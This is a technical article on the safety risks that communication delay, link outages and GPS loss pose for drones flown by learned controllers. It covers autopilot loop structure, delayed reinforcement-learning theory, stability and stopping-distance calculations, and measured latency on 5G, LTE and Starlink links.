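# Communication delay, link outages and GPS loss as safety risks for drones flown by learned controllers

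## What a remotely supervised drone needs from its links

A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Onboard software keeps it level and moves it from place to place, while a person or a computer on the ground sets its task and watches its progress. The computer on the ground, called the ground station, sends commands and, when several drones fly together, keeps a shared record of their positions. The command link is the radio, cellular or satellite connection that carries commands to the drone and brings status data back. Most drones that fly outdoors also depend on signals from navigation satellites, which an onboard receiver uses to compute the drone's position. Engineers call these satellite systems GNSS. GPS is strictly the American system, but people commonly use the name for all of them.

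Both inputs can arrive late or stop. Autopilot designers have long faced this problem, but learned controllers handle it differently from hand-written ones. A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network that maps what the drone observes to an action. It learns this mapping by trial and error, usually in a simulator (reinforcement learning), or by copying recorded flights (imitation learning). An engineer who writes a control law by hand can add a rule for missing data, but a network's response depends on its training. If its input describes where the drone was a moment ago and nothing marks it as old (a stale observation), the network computes an action for that earlier position. This can cause a collision when the drone is close to a wall or another aircraft.

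### From motor speeds to missions

PX4, an open-source autopilot for small drones, has a typical software structure. Its standard controllers use hand-written control laws, and the figures its developers publish are settings rather than flight measurements.

PX4's *Controller Diagrams* describes a cascade in which each controller's output is the target for the next. The position controller outputs a velocity proportional to the distance between where the drone is and where it should be. The velocity controller turns the velocity error into an acceleration, which the software converts into a thrust and a tilt angle, because a multicopter (a drone held up by several rotors) moves sideways by tilting. The attitude controller turns the tilt error into a rate of rotation, and the innermost controller, the angular-rate controller, turns the error in that rate into motor commands. The mission layer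 sits above the cascade and covers which waypoint comes next, whether to give way, and when to go home.

The inner layers have to be fast. As a rule of thumb, attitude loops run hundreds of times a second and position loops at least tens of times, while the mission layer may change its output only every few seconds. In PX4 each loop runs faster than the one outside it, according to AeroCoder's *Controller Diagrams*, an unofficial guide. Loop rates differ less in ArduPilot, the other widely used open-source autopilot. Almost all of its loops run at 400 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 milliseconds, according to a reply in the forum thread *What is the EKF3 publishing frequency and PIDs loops frequency for Loiter mode?* A forum reply is weak evidence, but only the order of magnitude matters here. A radio link that takes 100 milliseconds to deliver a message would leave a 400 Hz loop without new data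 for 40 cycles, and a multicopter has no natural tendency to stay level. Stabilisation therefore stays on the aircraft, and only the outer layers can depend on a link.

### Where the network can sit

A learned controller can replace one or more of these layers, and which computer it runs on determines what must be sent over the command link.

Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, put the network on the flight controller, the small onboard computer that drives the motors. They trained policies in a simulator, converted them to a compact format and built them into PX4, where a single network replaces the whole control cascade and turns a target position into motor commands. PX4's *Neural Network Control* lists two such options, both experimental: a generic module for networks that users train themselves, and RAPTOR, a pre-trained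 controller that works on different quadrotors without further training. With the network on board, the link carries little, perhaps an occasional new target and some status data in return. If the link fails, the drone remains stable and flies on towards its last target, but it misses updates that only the ground station could have supplied, such as a changed route or the position of another aircraft. The same holds for a more modest onboard design, in which the network picks velocities or waypoints and hand-written control loops compute the motor commands.

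A network at the ground station can use the positions of every drone in the shared record, but each decision then depends on the link in both directions. The drone sends down its position and velocity, and the station sends back a velocity command or waypoint. If each direction takes 0.1 s and the computation takes 0.02 s, the command reaches the drone 0.22 s after the measurements it was based on, and the drone keeps using it until the next one arrives.

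The third place the controller can run is an edge server, a computer close to the cellular base station. This suits neural networks that need more computing power than a small drone can carry, typically those that process camera images. The drone may then have to send video, which is far more data than a few numbers for position and speed, and it still has to wait for commands to come back.

Edge designs get a lot of research attention. Zhang, Furqan and colleagues (2025), in *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems*, reviewed 458 papers from 2015 to July 2024 and counted keywords. Edge-connected drones were the most common type of system, with 344 mentions, and network disconnection was the most common threat, with 330. These counts measure what researchers write about, not how often links fail, and the review is not limited to learned controllers.

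### Late, missing and old

Latency is the time from when a message is sent, or a measurement is taken, to when it is used. Jitter is the variation in latency from one message to the next. Packet loss is the share of messages that never arrive, and an outage is an unbroken period in which no usable message or position fix arrives. The most important quantity for a controller is the age of information, which is the time since the newest data it holds were generated. If those data were generated at time *g*(*t*), their age at time *t* is *t* − *g*(*t*).

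If a receiver takes a position fix every 0.2 s and each fix reaches the controller 0.2 s late, the controller's latest fix is between 0.2 and 0.4 s old. The fix taken at time zero arrives at 0.2 s and stays in use until the next one, taken at 0.2 s, arrives at 0.4 s. The age then drops back to 0.2 s and climbs again, although the latency never changes. At 10 m/s, the drone has travelled between 2 and 4 m since the fix in use was taken.

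If jitter delays the second fix by another 0.03 s, the age peaks at 0.43 s. If that fix never arrives, the controller has to wait until 0.6 s for the fix taken at 0.4 s. The age then reaches 0.6 s, in which the drone travels 6 m. A two-second outage that begins as the first fix arrives raises the age to 2.2 s and the distance to 22 m. In general, the age peaks at *L* + (*n* + 1)*T*, where *L* is a constant latency, *n* is the number of consecutive losses and *T* is the interval between fixes.

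The formula also shows why the packet loss rate alone is a poor description of a link. Two links can each lose ten messages in a hundred, but if one loses them singly and the other loses all ten in a row, the age never exceeds 0.6 s on the first and reaches 2.4 s on the second. Losses are called bursty when they cluster, so that one lost message makes the next loss more likely.

### How a GPS fix becomes a position

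The 2 to 4 m in the timeline applies to a controller that uses raw GPS fixes, which few autopilots do. Receivers on small drones commonly deliver several fixes a second, as in the timeline. At the timeline's rate of five a second, a 400 Hz control loop would run 80 times between fixes. A state estimator fills the gap with onboard software that combines GPS and other sensors into a running estimate of position, speed and attitude. Its fastest source is the inertial measurement unit, a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes that needs no outside signal. PX4 requires at least 100 readings a second from this unit.

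PX4's estimator is an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the drone's state from inertial readings and then corrects the prediction with each measurement, weighted by how uncertain both are. To handle late measurements, it estimates the drone's state at a past moment instead of the present. It buffers incoming data, matches each GPS fix with the inertial readings from the moment of the fix, and corrects the state for that moment. A second, simpler filter then carries the result forward to the present using the inertial data collected since. Gamagedara, Lee and Snyder apply the same idea to a high-precision receiver in *Quadrotor State Estimation with IMU and Delayed Real-time Kinematic GPS*, and they state its main assumption, which is that the delay is known.

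Often nobody knows the exact delay of a drone's GPS receiver. PX4's *Parameter Reference* gives a default of 110 milliseconds. *Galilean State Estimation for Inertial Navigation Systems with Unknown Time Delay* (Delama, Scheiber and colleagues, 2026) reports delays of 50 to 300 milliseconds for commercial receivers, with a further 20 to 30 milliseconds of jitter. An owner who fits a 300-millisecond receiver and keeps the default has a timing error of 190 milliseconds, which at 10 m/s produces a position error of 1.9 m along the direction of flight.

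When GPS fixes stop altogether, the estimator continues from inertial data alone, which is called dead reckoning. The error grows quickly because the software integrates acceleration twice to get position, so a constant acceleration error *b* becomes a position error of ½*bt*². A one-degree error in estimated attitude makes gravity appear as about 0.17 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which produces 2 m of position error after 5 s and 77 m after 30 s. By default, PX4 allows 5 s without any measurement that limits velocity drift, then marks the horizontal position as invalid. Optical flow (a downward camera that tracks the ground) or another sensor of speed or position can keep the estimate valid without GPS. For hovering drones, PX4 also checks the estimated position error. The nominal threshold is 5 m, but an estimate that has been valid becomes invalid only at 2.5 times that, 12.5 m.

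In the first seconds after GPS loss, a learned controller keeps receiving position estimates at the usual rate and in the usual format while their error grows. Unless the designers also feed the estimator's uncertainty to the network, nothing in its input shows whether a position is still based on satellite signals.

### When nothing arrives

The standard responses to a lost link differ mostly in how much the drone must still measure. A global position is a latitude and longitude, usually obtained from GPS. A local position is a distance from an arbitrary starting point, which optical flow can supply.

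| Action | What the drone does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last command (hold-last-command) | Follows the last instruction until a new one arrives | Nothing for a tilt command; a velocity or position estimate for a speed or a waypoint |
| Hover | Stays in place (a fixed-wing drone circles) | A valid position estimate |
| Predict | Extrapolates the missing data and flies on | Recent data, and an estimate of its own motion |
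| Return home | Flies back to a stored point | A global position and the stored home position |
| Land | Comes down at the current spot | A local position estimate |
| Descend | Comes down without holding its place | No position estimate |
| Terminate | Turns off the controllers; may release a parachute | No position estimate |

Autopilots usually use several of these in sequence. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a drone that loses its pilot's radio signal first keeps flying with the last known stick position. For most failures, it then holds still for a while in case contact returns, before taking the action its owner has chosen. The defaults in version 1.16 are 0.5 s on the last stick position (5 m at 10 m/s), 5 s of holding, and a return home.

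PX4's default settings are less reassuring when the controller is on the ground. PX4 does nothing when it loses the ground station unless the owner selects an action. A separate 1 s timeout covers "offboard" control, in which a program outside the autopilot supplies the targets. When it expires, PX4 switches to a mode in which a pilot steers by stick, which helps only if a pilot is there. If the owner has set up a link as high-latency, as with a satellite modem, the autopilot waits 120 s before it counts the link as lost. The owner can adjust all of these values, and choosing them is part of designing safe switching.

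A drone that loses its command link usually hovers or returns home, but it can do neither if it has also lost GPS and has no other source of position. In autonomous flight, PX4 then chooses a fallback based on the position information it still has: it returns if it has a global position, lands if it has only a local one, and otherwise descends. Monitor.hr's *Kad dron odluči otići "na svoju ruku"*, a short second-hand news item, describes the equivalent in consumer drones, which switch to a manual mode and then drift with the wind.

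### Lost, jammed and falsified signals

Tunnels, tall buildings, faulty antennas and congested radio channels all interrupt signals by accident. In jamming, someone deliberately transmits noise strong enough to drown out the satellite signals, the command link or both. The controller may receive nothing in either case. An accidental gap often ends when the drone moves on, and there is no particular reason for GPS and the command link to fail together. But a jammer can cover a whole area for as long as its operator likes and block both at once, so the drone can't hover in place or return home when it loses the command link. Failure rates from ordinary operation are therefore a poor guide to jamming. The review by Zhang and colleagues does not cover deliberate attacks.

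In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals that make the receiver compute regular, precise but wrong position fixes. Unlike in an outage, data keep arriving, so the age of information stays low and no timeout expires. A drone that uses these fixes to return home flies to the wrong place while its status indicators show no fault.

A drone can detect false GPS fixes only if it has something to compare them with. PX4 compares them with its own prediction and offers two policies for when they disagree. The default treats GPS as generally reliable, so if the mismatch lasts long enough and the estimator has no other source of position, it resets to the GPS position. The alternative, meant for places where GPS may be lost permanently, rejects the suspect fixes as long as any other source of position or velocity remains. The default can move the estimate to a false position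 in mid-flight, which the developers call potentially dangerous. The stricter policy can keep rejecting good fixes if the estimate has drifted too far during an outage. Neither policy helps if the signals are false when the drone starts up, because the estimator has no earlier position to compare them with.

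## Theory: why old information leads to wrong actions

A drone that acts on old data can crash for several reasons, and theory helps to distinguish them. The results below are mostly theorems and calculations with round numbers. The only measurements are from an experiment on a simulated control task and a set of Wi-Fi delays, so the results don't show how often a real drone with a learned controller would crash.

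### What a delay hides

Reinforcement learning usually models a control problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the system is in some state and the controller picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, and the controller receives a reward, a number that the designer sets high for good outcomes and low for bad ones. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. For a drone, the state might be its position and velocity and those of nearby obstacles, and the action might be a velocity command. The reward might be progress towards the target, minus a large penalty for a collision.

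The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, the past has no further effect on what happens next. A controller that observes the current state therefore needs no memory.

A delay breaks this assumption. Suppose each command moves a drone 1 m forwards or 1 m back, and observations arrive two steps late. The newest observation puts the drone 3 m from a wall. If the last two commands were both "forwards", the drone is now 1 m from the wall and must not advance again. If both were "back", it is 5 m away and can safely advance. The observation is the same in both cases, so a controller that uses only the observation must respond to both in the same way. With a delay of Δ steps, the controller receives the state *s*(*t* − Δ), but the next state depends on *s*(*t*), which depends on the Δ commands sent since the observation.

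In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) trained Soft Actor-Critic, a common learning algorithm, on the simplest of their simulated control tasks, with every action taking effect one step late. The network did little better than random when its only input was the observation, but it learned the task once they added the pending action. The network had trained with the delay from the start, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the failure. The task did not involve a drone, but Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021) say more generally that delays often stop algorithms from learning anything substantial.

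### Adding the pending commands

The standard repair is to redefine the state. The controller receives the last observed state together with every command it has sent since, and this combination is the augmented state:

*x*(*t*) = (*s*(*t* − Δ), *a*(*t* − Δ), …, *a*(*t* − 1))

An old position *s*(*t* − Δ) and all later commands are enough to work out where the drone is now, or at least how likely each position is. Anything older is redundant, because its effects are already part of that state. So the delayed problem becomes an ordinary MDP again, and standard algorithms apply. The dissertation *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the approach back to 1972, and *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) still starts from it.

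Augmenting the state makes the problem much larger. With *S* possible states, *A* possible actions and a delay of Δ steps, there are *S* × *A*^Δ augmented states. For five actions and a ten-step delay, the number of states grows by a factor of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, so a problem with 1,000 states grows to almost 10 billion. Finding the best policy under constant delay is also NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

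Because a neural network does not store a table of states, adding pending commands enlarges it less than the number of possible combinations suggests. If each command consists of three numbers, ten pending commands add only 30 inputs, which even a small onboard computer can handle. The added difficulty is mostly in training, because the network has to learn from experience what happens under all those combinations.

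### Delays in both directions

In *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) studied two kinds of delay relevant here. With an observation delay, the controller learns the state late. With an action delay, its command takes effect late. They proved that an MDP with these delays can be reduced to one without them that differs only in the size of its state set. When the delays are constant, both kinds have the same effect and can be added together. A controller with an observation delay of three steps and an action delay of two therefore needs its last five commands, just as it would with a five-step delay of either kind.

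For a controller at the ground station, the best achievable performance therefore depends on the total delay, so cutting the same amount from either direction of the link has the same effect. At 50 decisions a second, the total delay of 0.22 s in the earlier ground-station example is 11 steps, which means 11 commands are pending.

The equivalence does not hold for lost messages. The drone still receives its next command if a status message is lost, but if a command is lost, it keeps executing an old one. The ground station's list of pending commands then includes one that never took effect. Ramstedt and colleagues' method for measuring delays would also detect this, because each observation carries the timestamp of the command the drone was executing at the time.

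### When the delay varies

If the delay changes from step to step, the controller needs the age of the last observation as well as the observation itself and the pending commands. A position fix that is two steps old can contain the same numbers as one that is eight steps old, but six more commands have acted on the drone since the older fix.

Ramstedt and colleagues built this into a random-delay MDP. Its state contains the last observation, the last *K* commands, and the measured observation and action delays, where *K* is the longest combined delay in steps. When messages arrive out of order, the controller keeps the one with the newest data and discards the rest. The observation delay grows by one each step until something new arrives, following the same sawtooth pattern as the age of information.

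Choosing *K* is a practical problem. The same researchers recorded delays between a computer and a flying robot over Wi-Fi. Some outliers reached 1 s, which would require 50 pending commands at 20 ms per step. But newer messages almost always overtook any that took longer than 80 ms, so the researchers capped the delay at 80 ms and saw no visible effect on performance. No *K* covers a lost packet, because its delay is infinite. The researchers advise discarding observations older than *K* and having a separate procedure for when too many in a row are too old. This happens during a long outage, so a fallback controller has to handle it.

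Later work has similar limits. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) also assumes a maximum delay, and its controller uses observations in the order they were generated. Almost all of this theory also requires accurate timestamps. As of 2023, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* reported no known work on controllers that receive observations or execute actions with a delay of unknown length. This gap matters for drones because the exact delay of a GPS receiver is often unknown.

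*Networked Markov Decision Processes With Delays*, by Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith, provides the closest model of a ground station that directs several drones. A central controller receives late information from several connected subsystems, and its commands take effect late. They proved that the best controller needs only a limited history of measurements and commands, and they calculated its length. In their model, links delay messages but never lose or corrupt them.

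### When an observation never arrives

Missing observations fit the same scheme, except that the list of commands grows by one each step until the next observation resets it. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, studied controllers that observe the state only occasionally. The last observed state and the commands since then still contain everything relevant.

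If the last observation was uncertain, as a GPS fix is, a probability distribution over the state at that time replaces it. *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations* proves that this distribution and all commands issued since are enough to choose the best action. It also proves that a shorter delay never lowers the best achievable reward, and that as the delay grows without limit, the controller does no better than one that observes nothing.

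How much reward does a delay cost, then, if the controller makes the best possible use of its data? Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, derived an upper bound. One part of it compares two averages over the states *s* that the drone might be in, where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in state *s*:

average of [max over *a* of *r*(*s*, *a*)] − max over *a* of [average of *r*(*s*, *a*)]

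The left-hand term is the reward the controller would get if it observed the state before choosing an action. The right-hand term is the reward it gets if it must choose one action for all the states that are still possible. The other part of the bound accounts for the different situations the two controllers reach. If the system is deterministic, meaning that a state and an action fix the next state exactly, both parts are zero and the delay causes no loss. If chance has spread the possible states widely, the loss can be large. A drone in still air is close to deterministic. Gusts, or another aircraft with unknown intentions, make its future states less certain, so the loss can be larger.

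The loss can increase abruptly as the delay grows. Chen and colleagues constructed a problem in which a delay of *d* steps causes no loss, but a delay of *d* + 1 steps makes the controller miss the best action half the time. Suppose a drone approaches a wall with an opening on the left or the right, with equal probability, and has to commit to a side at step 11. With ten steps of delay, the observation from step 1 arrives just in time to show which side is open, but with eleven the controller has to guess. The example is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee that a drone that copes with one delay will cope with a slightly longer one.

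Their results on learning are more encouraging. Even with late or missing observations, an algorithm can learn a policy close to the best possible under those conditions, and do so about as efficiently as in an ordinary MDP in terms of the number of states and actions. But even the best policy under those conditions may be a poor one. The results for missing observations also require that losses are independent and that the controller is told of each one. The sharper result requires a loss rate below 1/*A*, where *A* is the number of actions, or 20% with five actions.

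Treating message losses as independent is a strong assumption. At a loss rate of 10%, the chance of losing ten particular messages in a row would be one in 10 billion if losses were independent. If losses come in bursts, the chance can be many orders of magnitude higher.

### When corrections come too late

A delayed controller can also fail when nothing random happens at all. Consider a drone that is trying to hover at a point, with *e*(*t*) as its distance from that point along a line. As in PX4's position controller, the commanded speed is proportional to that distance. If the drone follows the command instantly,

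*e*′(*t*) = −*K* *e*(*t*)

where *e*′ is the rate of change of *e* and the gain *K* sets how hard the controller corrects. At *K* = 2 per second, a drone that is 1 m away flies back at 2 m/s, and the error shrinks smoothly to zero. If the position is *d* seconds old, the equation becomes

*e*′(*t*) = −*K* *e*(*t* − *d*)

On the border between oscillations that die out and oscillations that grow, the error swings steadily, as *e*(*t*) = cos(*ωt*). Putting this into the equation gives *ω* sin(*ωt*) = *K* cos(*ωt* − *ωd*). The two sides match at every moment if *ωd* = π/2, which turns the cosine into a sine, and *ω* = *K*. The shortest delay that sustains a steady swing is therefore

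*d* = π/(2*K*)

The error dies out if the delay is below this value, but each swing is larger than the last if the delay is above it. At *K* = 2 the limit is 0.79 s.

At the limit, the delay is a quarter of a full swing, so when the drone passes through its target, the controller is still using the position from when the drone was farthest away. It therefore commands full speed when it should command none, and the drone overshoots.

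A quicker controller tolerates less delay because it moves the drone farther before the effect of its correction shows up in the data. Even below the stability limit, a drone that starts from rest will overshoot its target if the delay exceeds 1/(2.718*K*), which is less than a quarter of that limit.

| Gain *K* (per second) | Longest delay without overshoot | Longest stable delay |
|---|---|---|
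| 1 | 0.37 s | 1.57 s |
| 2 | 0.18 s | 0.79 s |
| 5 | 0.07 s | 0.31 s |
| 10 | 0.04 s | 0.16 s |

With 0.22 s of total delay, the ground-station controller would overshoot but remain stable at a gain of 5, and would be unstable at a gain of 10. Overshoot that is harmless in an open field can cause a collision 1 m from a wall. Jitter lowers the limit slightly. James Yorke proved in 1970 that this loop stays stable under any pattern of varying delay as long as the longest delay is below 1.5/*K*, which is 0.75 s at *K* = 2. A real drone tolerates less delay than this because it also needs time to tilt and accelerate.

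A learned controller has no single gain, but how strongly its command responds to a small change in observed position plays a similar role in each situation. Training without delay tends to favour fast, strong corrections, so the policy with the best score in an ideal simulator may be among the first to oscillate over a slow link. No general method exists for proving that such a policy is stable, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) lists stability certification as an open problem. Because the delay limit depends on *K*, any single figure for all drones needs a good deal of justification. This includes the limit that researchers fitted to a drone swarm and extended to all learning algorithms.

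### Stopping distance

Instability takes several swings to build up, but a late reaction can cause a collision the first time the drone has to brake. A drone that flies at speed *v* and brakes at *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. At 10 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 10 m. If the command to brake takes effect *d* seconds late, the drone covers another *vd* at full speed:

stopping distance = *vd* + *v*²/(2*b*)

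Half a second of delay increases the stopping distance from 10 m to 15 m. If the controller brakes 10 m from a wall because that was enough in a simulator without delay, the drone travels the first 5 m at full speed and hits the wall at about 7 m/s, with half its original kinetic energy. In a 2 s outage under hold-last-command, it would hit the wall at 10 m/s without braking.

Flying slower shortens the braking distance proportionally more than the distance covered during the delay. At 20 m/s the drone needs 40 m to brake, and half a second of delay adds 10 m, or 25%. At 5 m/s it needs 2.5 m to brake, and the same delay adds another 2.5 m, or 100%. A slow drone between buildings can therefore have a large relative error in its safety margin even though the distances are small.

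Two drones flying head-on towards each other, both at 10 m/s, need 15 m each to react and stop, so they have to start reacting when they are 30 m apart. Without the delay, 20 m would be enough. This assumes that both drones brake. If one has lost its link and flies on, it covers 25 m in the 2.5 s that the other needs to react and stop. The required separation therefore rises to 40 m, and the stationary drone still has to get out of the way.

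Swerving takes less room than braking. A drone accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² moves 2 m in about 0.9 s, and in that time two drones with a closing speed of 20 m/s come 18 m closer. A half-second delay increases this to 28 m. The delay adds the same 10 m if the controller brakes instead.

### How many measurements an estimator needs

The stopping distances assume that the position is accurate once the data arrive, but a state estimator cannot supply an accurate position if it misses too many measurements. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) studied how often measurements must arrive to keep the average squared error finite. They assumed a linear system with random noise, in which each measurement arrives with probability *λ*, independently of the others.

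The simplest case has a single quantity whose prediction error grows by a factor *a* at each step without a measurement, with *a* greater than one. After *n* losses in a row, the squared error has grown by roughly *a*²ⁿ, and the probability of such a run is (1 − *λ*)ⁿ. Longer runs are rarer but do more damage. Their combined contribution stays finite only if (1 − *λ*)*a*² is less than one, which gives the critical arrival rate:

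*λ* > 1 − 1/*a*²

If the error doubles every second and measurements are sent once a second, more than 75% of them have to arrive. With five measurements a second, the error grows by only 15% between them, and just over 24% is enough. For systems with several interacting quantities, Sinopoli and colleagues proved that a critical arrival rate exists and gave lower and upper bounds for it.

The result has limited relevance to GPS because dead-reckoning error from a constant acceleration bias grows quadratically, not exponentially. In this model *a* is then one, the critical rate is zero, and any positive arrival rate keeps the average error finite. But a finite error can still be far too large. With the one-degree attitude error from the earlier example, a drone that gets one fix every 30 s would drift up to 77 m between fixes, which is too far to avoid a wall. The critical rate matters more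 where the underlying motion is unstable, which is another reason to keep stabilisation on board.

### Telling the causes apart

Missing information, loop instability and unfamiliar inputs can all end in the same crash, but they need different remedies.

When something unpredictable has happened since the last observation, such as a gust pushing the drone sideways or another aircraft turning, the controller's data do not include it. Training cannot recover this missing information. The only options are to get newer data, from a faster link or an onboard sensor, or to fly more slowly and keep a larger distance.

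Delay can cause instability even when everything is predictable. The drone's current position can be calculated from the old observation and the commands not yet reflected in it, but the controller keeps correcting the old error. A gentler controller fixes this, as does one that first predicts the current state. In a deterministic system with a perfect model, prediction removes the effect of the delay entirely.

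Unfamiliar inputs are a problem specific to learned controllers. In a simulator without outages, the observed position always changes in step with the velocity. During a real outage, a controller that uses raw fixes may receive a frozen position and an onboard velocity reading of 10 m/s. It was never trained on that combination, so its output could be almost anything. Imitation learning has a related weakness. A small error takes the drone to a state that the recorded flights do not cover, where the network makes further errors, and the total error can grow with the square of the flight's length. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* warns that a delay can make this worse, because a delayed controller visits different states from the expert it copies. The remedy is to include delays and outages in the training data.

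Experiments can partly separate these causes. In a simulator without wind, noise or unpredictable traffic, pending commands can replace any information lost to a fixed, known delay, so the damage must come from the controller. Growing swings suggest instability. If retraining with the delay and the pending commands solves the problem, the information was sufficient. By the same reasoning, a simulator with little randomness will underestimate the harm from missing information, even if it reproduces the delays perfectly.

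### Why the theorems do not bound a collision rate

Several of these results are guarantees, but they can't serve as safety limits for a neural network. The augmented state makes a best policy possible in principle, but training may not find it. Chen and colleagues analyse a learning algorithm, but it works only with finite sets of states and actions and keeps a separate count for each combination. Its performance bound is also very loose at realistic scales. With 1,000 states, five actions and flights of 100 steps, the algorithm would need trillions of flights before the bound ruled out the worst possible result, assuming the bound's unspecified constant is about one. Real drones are probably much easier to control than the worst case the bound covers, but the theorem doesn't show how much easier.

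The theorems also concern average reward, which can hide collisions. If a completed flight earns 1 point, an aborted flight 0 and a crash −10, a policy that completes 99% of its flights and crashes on 1% averages 0.89 points. A cautious policy that completes 89%, aborts the rest and never crashes has the same average.

Finally, the models assume that observations may be old but have not been falsified, and that the drone carries out the commands it receives. GPS spoofing violates the first assumption. An ordinary autopilot can violate the second, because once PX4's offboard timeout expires, the drone no longer follows the pending commands. Finding a particular learned controller's collision rate requires flying it, in simulation or outdoors, with delays and outages like those on real links.

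## Records from real operations: link delays, GPS interference and incidents

Since 2024, several research teams have measured command links from drones in flight. Their results provide measured values for the latency and outages in the calculations above. The flights tested the links and not the control software, so the results do not show how a learned controller would perform under these conditions. The incidents later in this section come from official investigations and news reports, some of which rely on a single operator's account.

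### Delays in normal flight

In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the total delay a controller at the ground station would face. They timed each command from when the ground station sent it until the drone's acknowledgement or updated status came back. They used the same equipment on a commercial 5G network in Sivas, Türkiye, and a private one in Trondheim, Norway.

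Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (*A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, 2026) flew an LTE (4G) modem and a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's low-orbit satellite network, over a semi-rural part of the United States. Figaro, Rossato and colleagues (*Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity*, 2026) put the same type of terminal on an eight-rotor drone in Sicily. Baltaci, Meer and colleagues (*Multi-Connectivity for UAVs*, 2026) used an Airbus site near Munich to compare a satellite link, a private 5G network and a mesh, in which drones relay data directly to each other. The Munich figures below come from ground tests before the flights.

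| Link | Typical round trip | Slow or missing messages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public 5G, Türkiye | 98 ms on average | 5% at 150 ms or more, 1% at 175 ms or more | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Private 5G, Norway | 67.5 ms on average | 5% at 73 ms or more, 1% at 76 ms or more | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Public LTE, US | Under 150 ms | About 20% over 150 ms; 0.56% lost | Chintareddy and colleagues |
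| Starlink, US | Under 50 ms | 5% over 50 ms; 0.69% lost | Chintareddy and colleagues |
| Starlink, Sicily | Under 50 ms | Spikes of up to 140 ms; occasional losses | Figaro and colleagues |
| Drone mesh, Germany | About 5 ms | A few seconds to reconnect | Baltaci and colleagues |
| Private 5G, Germany | About 30 ms | A few seconds to reconnect | Baltaci and colleagues |
| Satellite, Germany | 150–200 ms | A few minutes to reconnect | Baltaci and colleagues |

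Most of these delays are short. A drone flying at 10 m/s travels about 1 m in 98 ms and 1.75 m in 175 ms. Such delays could still make a fast-reacting controller unstable. At a gain of 10, the hovering loop in the theory section is guaranteed to remain stable under varying delay only if the delay stays below 150 ms, and about 5% of the measurements in Türkiye were 150 ms or more.

Some messages may have arrived later than the table shows, because Mehmood and colleagues grouped their measurements into one-second windows. If a drone receives ten messages in a second, and nine take 90 ms while the tenth takes a full second, the average is 181 ms, which hides the message most likely to cause a collision. Their published percentiles also stop at the slowest 1%. At ten messages a second, a one-in-a-thousand delay occurs every 100 seconds on average, so several would occur on an ordinary flight.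 The standard deviation they give for Türkiye, 10.9 ms, is slightly too small to fit their mean and their slowest 5%, so the tail figures are best treated as approximate.

The private network was faster on average but had more jitter, 24 ms compared with 11 ms. The two networks differed in location, traffic and routing, so the comparison does not show that private networks are faster in general.

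In Sicily, Starlink's round-trip time jumped about every 13 seconds, which Figaro and colleagues attribute mainly to the terminal switching between satellites or between beams of the same satellite. A simulated channel that draws each delay independently would not reproduce this regularity. Chintareddy and colleagues found that round-trip times also changed within months, with measurements of 40 to 60 ms in September 2025 and 20 to 30 ms that December.

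The two Starlink teams got different results on manoeuvres. The drone in Sicily occasionally lost its link when it flew fast and changed its attitude sharply. Chintareddy and colleagues found almost no correlation between latency and bank or pitch as their aircraft flew a racetrack pattern. Their ground tests suggest that both results could be right, because the effect depended on the terminal's orientation. When they tilted it 60° to the south, the round trip exceeded 800 ms and almost no data got through, but most other orientations worked acceptably. A multicopter braking at 5 m/s² tilts by about 27°, so ordinary braking probably won't interrupt the link, but a violent swerve to avoid another aircraft might.

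A second link can protect against outages, but a satellite link that takes minutes to reconnect has to be running before the first link fails. Data can still arrive late when several links are running. Baltaci and colleagues spread one data stream over their three links with multipath TCP, which delivers everything strictly in order. Data that came quickly over the mesh had to wait for earlier data still on its way by satellite, and the receiver then got it all at once. In-order delivery suits file transfers, but a controller does better if it keeps only the newest data, which is Ramstedt and colleagues' rule.

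### Handovers and outages

A mobile network consists of cells, each with its own antenna, and hands a moving device over from one cell to the next. On the ground, buildings and hills block most distant antennas, but a drone in the air has a clear line of sight to many at once. *First Experiments with a 5G-Connected Drone* (2020) listed interference and unnecessary handovers among the known consequences in 4G networks.

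Chintareddy and colleagues counted 217 handovers in a one-hour flight. The rate rose from 2.2 a minute near the ground to 7.1 a minute at heights of roughly 90 to 140 m, even though the signal was 15 to 20 dB stronger there. The drone could receive 12 cells at those heights, up from 7, and many were about equally strong. Networks commonly switch a device when a neighbouring cell becomes 3 dB stronger (about twice the power), so small fluctuations in signal strength switched the drone back and forth between cells.

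Speed, as well as height, probably contributed to the increase, because the aircraft changed to winged flight as it climbed and a faster aircraft crosses more cells per minute. In *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption?*, Melo, Kadota and colleagues (2026) remove the effect of speed by counting handovers per kilometre. They reanalysed 547 recordings that another team had made on commercial 5G networks, and found 14.6 handovers per kilometre at 300 m, about 60% more than the 9.2 or so on the ground. In the American flight, the rate per minute more than tripled. Speed may not account for all of the difference between the two increases, because the networks also differed.

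In the American flight, 53.5% of handovers reduced round-trip latency, but the worst one added 275 ms.

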